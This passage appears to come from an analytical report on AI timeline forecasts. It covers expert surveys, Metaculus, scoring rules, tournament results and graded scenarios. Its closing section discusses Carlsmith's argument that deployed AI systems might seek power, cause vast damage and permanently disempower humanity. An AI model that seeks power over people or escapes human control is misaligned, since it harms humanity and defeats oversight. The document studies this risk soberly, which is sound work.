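The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with the one beside it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in the latest survey it is 56 years later. AI Impacts assigns people to the two questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of researcher. Portfolio reports that the survey team is not sure what causes the gap but suspects that definitions and wording play a part.

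One plausible cause is the order of the questions. Respondents in the occupations group first estimate dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts reports both dates, but the press usually quotes the earlier one. Grace herself called it biased to leave the occupations data out of the 2022 headline figure.

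Low response rates are another possible problem. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted its value because 85% of invited researchers had ignored it, and those who aren't much concerned about AI might not even have opened it. AI Impacts replied that few people abandon the survey after starting it. It also found that respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else. This answers the objection well for the extinction estimates, but it doesn't test whether people who expect AI soon are more likely to respond.

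The bias that AI Impacts could measure instead skews the results toward later dates. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that Asian respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while North Americans gave it the same chance within 74 years. Nobody has explained why the forecasts of people with similar training, who publish at the same conferences, differ by 44 years.

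### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

FRI repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked them when AGI might arrive.

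LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

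News reports tend to drop the condition. The experts did not say that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, because that median leaves out the 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. The unconditional probability is

$$P(\text{by } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. This is approximate, since medians across a panel don't multiply exactly, but it is the fairer number to set beside the 2042 of AI Impacts.

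The wording also complicates the results, because LEAP asked its panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, and expects other panelists to dispute it for five years, should answer 2040. FRI misreported a result from a similar question in an earlier survey. It presented the result as the chance of a "rapid" scenario for 2030, but the average expert had estimated that 23% of panelists would say this scenario matched events best. FRI corrected its report after a critic pointed out the mistake, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

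The panel had not given AGI dates in this form before, so there are no earlier dates to compare them with. The closest substitute is a repeated question about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most people hardly changed their answers.

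A median also doesn't show how far apart the panelists are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between experts. In 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). One of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude worked on about a year later.

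### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast at any time. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general AI", from about 1,900.

Metaculus's forecast for general AI has moved far more than the researchers' forecasts. Benjamin Todd wrote in 2025 that over four years it had dropped from 50 years away to five. In July 2026 the median was a little over six years away, so it had stopped falling, even though models had improved greatly in the meantime.

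For date questions, Metaculus averages the forecasters' probability curves, much as AI Impacts does, but gives recent forecasts more weight. Its help pages describe a rule that lines up the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th one a weight proportional to

$$w_n = e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 forecasts carry about half the total weight and the newest 200 about 90%. The median can therefore respond to news within days, whereas the AI Impacts survey was published more than a year and a half after it was conducted. But a self-selected group of 60 people who visit the site in the excitement after a product launch can also move the median.

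Metaculus forecasters also have to predict when somebody will run the tests, which may be long after a system could first have passed them.

### How much the definitions and the delay explain

The table also includes two forecasts from people closer to the companies. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results of an October 2026 survey about AGI, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers.

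| Source | Date of answers | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 50% by about 2057 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Passes four hard tests | Median October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks | 50% by about 2029 |
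| Jack Clark | May 2026 | Builds its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |

Definitions can matter a great deal, since a change of wording moves the AI Impacts date by 56 years. The Cybernews poll defined AGI loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of its respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The 50% point therefore falls around 2029, 13 years before the AI Impacts date. More than half also said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample must believe that the breakthrough has already happened or will happen within five years. With 103 respondents, these figures are only a rough guide.

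A looser definition doesn't always bring an earlier forecast, though. LEAP's milestone should be easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, because it excludes physical work and the AI can cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts still forecast it about 15 years later.

Differences in definition also can't explain why LEAP's panel disagrees with Lifland and colleagues. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts gave a very similar milestone only a 20% chance by 2039. Only LEAP's question allows for a deliberate slowdown, but that explains little of the gap. Even if a serious slowdown made the milestone impossible, a 30% chance of one would lower a 60% forecast only to 42%.

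The age of the answers matters most for AI Impacts. Its forecast date moved five years closer in the 14 months between its last two surveys. At that pace, a survey in December 2026 would give about 2033, close to the Metaculus date. The age of the answers could therefore account for roughly nine years of the difference, though nobody knows whether researchers have changed their minds that steadily. It explains almost none of the difference for LEAP, whose answers were only months old.

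### Who answers, and what they know

Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts sample, because their employers now publish less. Correcting for this would have only a small effect on the date when the average forecast for high-level machine intelligence reaches 50%. Suppose these researchers make up 2% of respondents but should make up 10%. Suppose also that they give a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, while everyone else gives 50%. The corrected average for 2042 would be about three percentage points higher. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two points a year, so the 50% date would come less than two years earlier.

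Selection has a stronger effect on the founders and timeline modellers in this comparison. People who think AGI is 50 years away have little reason to found a company to build it or spend years modelling its arrival. A poll of founders and modellers will therefore produce early dates whether or not those dates are right.

The heads of AI companies also have a financial reason to say that AGI is close, since investors fund much of the companies' spending. But the AI Futures Project has no model to sell, and its dates are at least as early as Clark's. Incentives therefore probably explain little of a 20-year gap, although a group known for predicting rapid progress may find it awkward to change its mind. Researchers who spend 15 minutes on a survey face few consequences if they answer carelessly.

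Company staff have also seen models that the public hasn't, which can help their forecasts a good deal in the short run. The AI Futures Project, for example, moved its dates earlier after METR examined Anthropic's unreleased models. But outsiders catch up when the models are released, usually within months. Inside knowledge can't by itself keep two groups' forecasts 20 years apart for long, unless it reveals a change in the pace of research that outsiders keep missing.

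Forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon restrict AI. Others thought governments would feel less need to act if companies held back voluntarily.

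### What happens after software

LEAP's panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, only a few years later than the recent trend implies. But both groups put AGI about 20 years after that milestone, even assuming it arrives this century.

Extending METR's trend gives a much shorter gap. Going from eight hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes eight doublings. That would take less than five years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and about two and a half years at the current rate of one every 3.6 months. The experts must think either that the doublings will slow sharply after 2030 or that an AI able to finish year-long software projects would still be far from doing a lawyer's or a manager's whole job. The models' poor results on judgement and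 the much shorter horizons that METR found in some other fields are evidence for the second view.

Interviews with researchers suggest the same division. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Nearly all expected agents to get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would then become explosive.

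Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025's developments about as well as people who expected it later. Good short-run forecasts therefore can't show which group is right about AGI. The two groups could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they differ over how much of the remaining work would be done by better software agents.

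## How forecasts are scored and how they have done

A forecast can be scored only if its question has a resolution rule, which sets what counts as a yes, who decides, and by when. Without one, two fair referees might disagree about whether a claim such as "AI will soon be much better at mathematics" had come true. "Will an AI system win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" is nearly precise enough, but the rule must also cover whether the system has to keep to the human time limit.

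### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

$$B=(p-o)^2 \qquad\qquad L=-\ln p_{\text{actual}}$$

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. Someone who gives 10% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.11. Someone who answers 50% gets 0.25 and 0.69 either way.

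A forecaster does best under either rule by stating what they really believe. If an event has a true probability *q*, someone who states *p* can expect a Brier score of

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term disappears when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. The second term does not depend on the forecaster's skill and is largest for events with a probability near 50%. A low score may therefore just mean that the questions were easy.

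The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most when a near-certain forecast is wrong. Suppose one person gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that superforecasters did better than the best AI system on one set of questions in spring 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059. A forecaster who gave 80% to everything that happened and 20% to everything that didn't would score 0.04. The questions come from a test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *ForecastBench*. They designed it so that nobody knows the answers when forecasts are submitted, so a model can't have read them in its training data. By July, the Forecasting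 Research Institute (FRI) thought that AI systems had matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Scores based on few questions are unreliable. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the scores of ten forecasters hired by Metaculus ranged from 0.005 to 0.16 depending on the topic, and some topics had fewer than 20 questions.

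Forecasters also check their calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to a hundred events should see about 70 of them happen. Calibration isn't enough, since someone who gives every day the average chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster also has to beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue.

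### What stands in for an AGI date

An expert who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 may not get a score until then, and the Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

FRI's LEAP panel avoids part of this problem by letting a majority of its own members decide whether AGI exists. The question then has a clear answer, but that answer is still an opinion, and the panel may not reach it for decades.

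The other substitute is a forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner. Grace and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the milestones their respondents expected within ten years would show which experts to trust. They also noted that political experts had predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation, but hoped AI experts would do better because technical progress is often more regular than politics.

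Superforecasters have earned their reputation over much shorter periods. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The year 2050 is about thirty times as far away as 300 days.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in June 2022 and took four months. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, in which participants had incentives to make accurate forecasts and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on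 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI's scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the year it first won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

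| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Putting these numbers into the Brier formula would be unfair, because FRI chose the thresholds afterwards to match the actual results. Each percentage is presumably the chance a forecaster gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should spread evenly between 0 and 100. The experts' figures are low but, apart from the one for the Olympiad, not remarkable. All four of the superforecasters' figures are about 20% or less. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give four figures this low about once in 600 tries. But the questions were not independent, because a single surge in the ability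 of language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI says this was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend algorithm.

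The climate results make it harder to conclude that the AI experts had better insight. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.6 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. We would see the same pattern if specialists simply tended to be optimistic about technology.

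### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

At least one group of forecasters who had seen ChatGPT did better. Epoch AI scored forecasts about 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were unusually bullish.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
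| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best scores on FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 72%, so those two forecasts were easier than they appear in the table. The median forecaster was furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and public concern, which they overestimated threefold.

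LEAP's panelists were much too low in their forecasts for a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so going from 14% to 33% means solving five problems instead of two, and several earlier models had between them already solved three. The 2030 forecast was still plainly too low, since a model reached it within weeks.

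The panel erred on METR's time horizon by assuming that the old pace would continue. In April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast was that the longest 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling every seven months, METR's old rate, although METR's more recent data already suggested four months or less. Doubling every four months would have given about six hours. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes according to the Forecasting Research Institute, or four hours according to Naam.

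AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024, the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Four weeks after he published his review, Claude contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a referee accepts that proof, Todd's forecast scores 0.86 on the Brier rule and 2.66 on the logarithmic one. No one can score the researchers' answer from the median alone, because a median of 2054 is compatible with either a 2% or a 15% chance of success by 2026.

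Todd concludes that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies expected too little, and that what the heads predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. His tally leans towards that conclusion because he made it in October. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as a model passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends, so he could count hardly any forecasts that were too high. Epoch's scoring at the end of 2025 doesn't have this problem, and it found errors in both directions.

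Ajeya Cotra declared her own forecast too low even sooner. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that she now expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's original tasks can't be used to measure a horizon that long. The last estimate based on them with any confidence was "at least 16 hours", which is within her January range. At the recent rate of growth, the true value in December would be about 60 hours, well above that range, so she was probably right to change her mind. But the evidence that her January forecast failed is an extrapolation, and her original question may never be resolved.

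### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* contains dozens of dated numbers, so its authors could check it like a timetable. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, where a pace of 1 means that events are on schedule:

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{time the scenario allowed}}{\text{time it took}}$$

In the scenario, published in April 2025, a company reaches a valuation of $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

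In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging by category of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse indicator. A preliminary update in July raised the overall estimate to about 75%. Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90%.

In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the advance runs from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it runs from about August 2027 to November 2028. Both calculations assume that everything slows by the same factor, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow further.

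Individual grades depend heavily on what the results are compared with. METR's 80% horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. The predicted score was hardly attainable, because faulty tasks in the benchmark limit an honest score to about 84%. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, compared with a predicted $18 billion, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

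Most of the scenario's descriptions also held up, such as its prediction that AI assistants would appear in 2025 but struggle to catch on. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and phrases like "struggle to catch on" leave a lot of room for judgment. Their grade also doesn't test calibration, because a scenario describes a single path without probabilities.

### Forecasts that came too early

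Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 computers would fool an average questioner about 30% of the time. When the founders of AI planned the field's first conference, held at Dartmouth College in 1956, they expected a small group to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses that plan as a case study. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years", as *Timeline of AI timelines* records.

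Forecasts about driverless cars have failed more than once. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists failed ones from 1958 and 2016, along with failed forecasts about medical diagnosis. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis by about 2020 also failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counted one correct prediction, the Olympiad gold, among five that had been settled. The incorrect ones included an end to the need for radiologists and an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

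The early pioneers' forecasts also don't represent the field as a whole. People remember Simon's forecast of human-level machines within twenty years because its error was interesting. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s didn't expect such machines by 2014, and they were right.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time it was made. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

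Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and people often quoted this finding. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

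| Predictor | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ a good deal, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because they know more about it or because people who already expected it soon chose to work on it.

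The habit of answering "about twenty years" remained after the correction. This is a bad sign, because forecasters who gave that same answer in 1970, 1990 and 2010 can't have been responding to evidence. The main expert surveys still fit the pattern. AI Impacts' date was about 18 years away when its respondents answered, and LEAP's was 24. That doesn't make the surveys wrong, since a forecast of twenty years will eventually be right if people keep repeating it.

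These failures also support the pessimists less than they seem to. AGI hasn't arrived, so the only predicted dates that have passed are ones that were too early. A forecast of 2100 might be just as far off, but nobody can tell yet.

### Will experts who were late on benchmarks be late on AGI?

Experts' underestimates of benchmark scores are evidence that AGI will come sooner than they expect only if the same mistake affects both forecasts. LEAP's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and they expected AGI, if it comes this century, by 2050. If the software milestone arrives in 2027 and the experts are right about the twenty years that follow it, AGI would arrive in 2047. If progress after the milestone is also twice as fast as they expect, AGI would arrive in 2037. Benchmark results can show that the experts misjudged the milestone by three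 years, but they provide very little evidence about whether AGI will take another twenty.

People can also expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. He differs from Lifland mainly over how much progress towards AGI a high benchmark score indicates. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

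Forecasters may have already corrected the mistake. Todd says his early forecasts were too low because he assumed a rate between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and that he had stopped doing so by the end of 2025. That error is therefore no reason to change his current AGI date, but it may be a reason to change LEAP's, since the panel was still forecasting seven-month doublings in spring 2026.

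Economic results would be better evidence, but they are mixed. Revenue has beaten forecasts by more than most benchmarks have. By July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the $90 billion that LEAP's superforecasters expected for December. The share of work tasks done with AI's help was 5.7% at the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4%. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but a model can be useful long before it can take over anyone's job.

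More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including ones on employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy. Another asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If someone trusts the two groups equally today, a yes should make them 90% confident that the experts had the better forecast, while a no should make them only 52% confident that the superforecasters did.

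## What timelines and limits imply for extinction scenarios

Estimating the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct requires much more than a date for human-level AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives each one a probability, so a reader can change the date and see how much the estimated risk changes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

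Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. This includes extinction, but also a future in which people survive with no power over anything important.

The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, have a realistic picture of what power over people would bring them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Most definitions of AGI require more than this. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. The table also gives figures from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Soares 2021, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*).

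| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% | 10% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 9% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 15% |
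| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 33% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 2% |
| All six | 5% | 69% | |

Carlsmith's total comes from multiplying his column:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't say which premises had changed.

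The last column of the table shows how much each premise contributes to the gap between the two men's totals. Because the probabilities multiply, each share is the logarithm of the ratio between their figures for that premise, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their totals. The date accounts for a tenth of the gap. Nearly two-thirds comes from the third and fifth premises, on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop the damage from spreading.

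With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the total risk is 7.9% times the chance that such systems can be built by 2070. If they were certain to be possible by then, the risk would be 7.9% instead of 5.1%. At a 30% chance it would be 2.4%, and at 10%, which Carlsmith thought too confident, it would be 0.8%. Forecasts by LEAP's experts, who are among the more cautious forecasters, imply a 60% chance of full AGI by 2065. Given current forecasts, the first premise alone is unlikely to make the risk small, and it can't raise the risk above 7.9%.

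An early date could matter more through its effect on the other premises. If powerful systems arrive within a few years, researchers will have less time to learn how to control them and governments less time to prepare. If an early arrival raised the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% each, the risk given that arrival would be 18%, more than twice the 7.9% that follows from certainty about the date alone. The 60% is invented, but Soares likewise told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

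### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

The multiplication itself is sound, as long as each probability takes the earlier premises as given:

$$P(A,B,C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A,B)$$

Soares objects to how people choose the later probabilities. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%. Six such premises multiply to 1.6%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. People also tend not to imagine properly what it would mean if the early premises had come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, something is badly wrong with the technology or with the institutions that oversee it, and the same fault makes the next stage more likely.

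Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. His better reply is that some arguments do need several things to be true. Dangerous AI has to be built and people have to fail to control it, and a person can reasonably doubt either.

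Soares notes that the chance of survival can be broken down in the same way. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three. Likewise, an AI catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises in his own argument were false, so he calls his estimate a lower bound, though he doesn't think it leaves out much risk.

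He also agreed that the fourth and fifth premises might be more closely linked than his numbers implied. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Because the range is so wide, the breakdown is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling on a number.

### What larger groups say

According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit anyone to a probability. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the 2023 AI Impacts survey were asked for one, but the questions were worded differently.

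| Group | What the question asked | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | The same | 3% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Future AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcomes | 10% |

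The third and last rows can't both be right, because the last row gives a higher probability to losing control of advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts asked different respondents each question, and mentioning loss of control was apparently enough to double the median. A twofold difference between surveys therefore means little, but the eightfold gap between the tournament's two groups, who answered the same question, is harder to attribute to wording.

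The tournament also defined extinction narrowly, as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the AI experts gave 12%. Both groups thought that an AI disaster would probably leave survivors. The AI Impacts question also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but is powerless, so its 5% should be higher than the tournament's 3% even if the respondents had identical beliefs.

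One expert respondent, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, expected AI to surpass people in all areas in about five years unless something changed, and thought human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not.

### How much of the disagreement is about dates

FRI tried to find out why such estimates differ. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so their views are further apart than those of typical experts would be.

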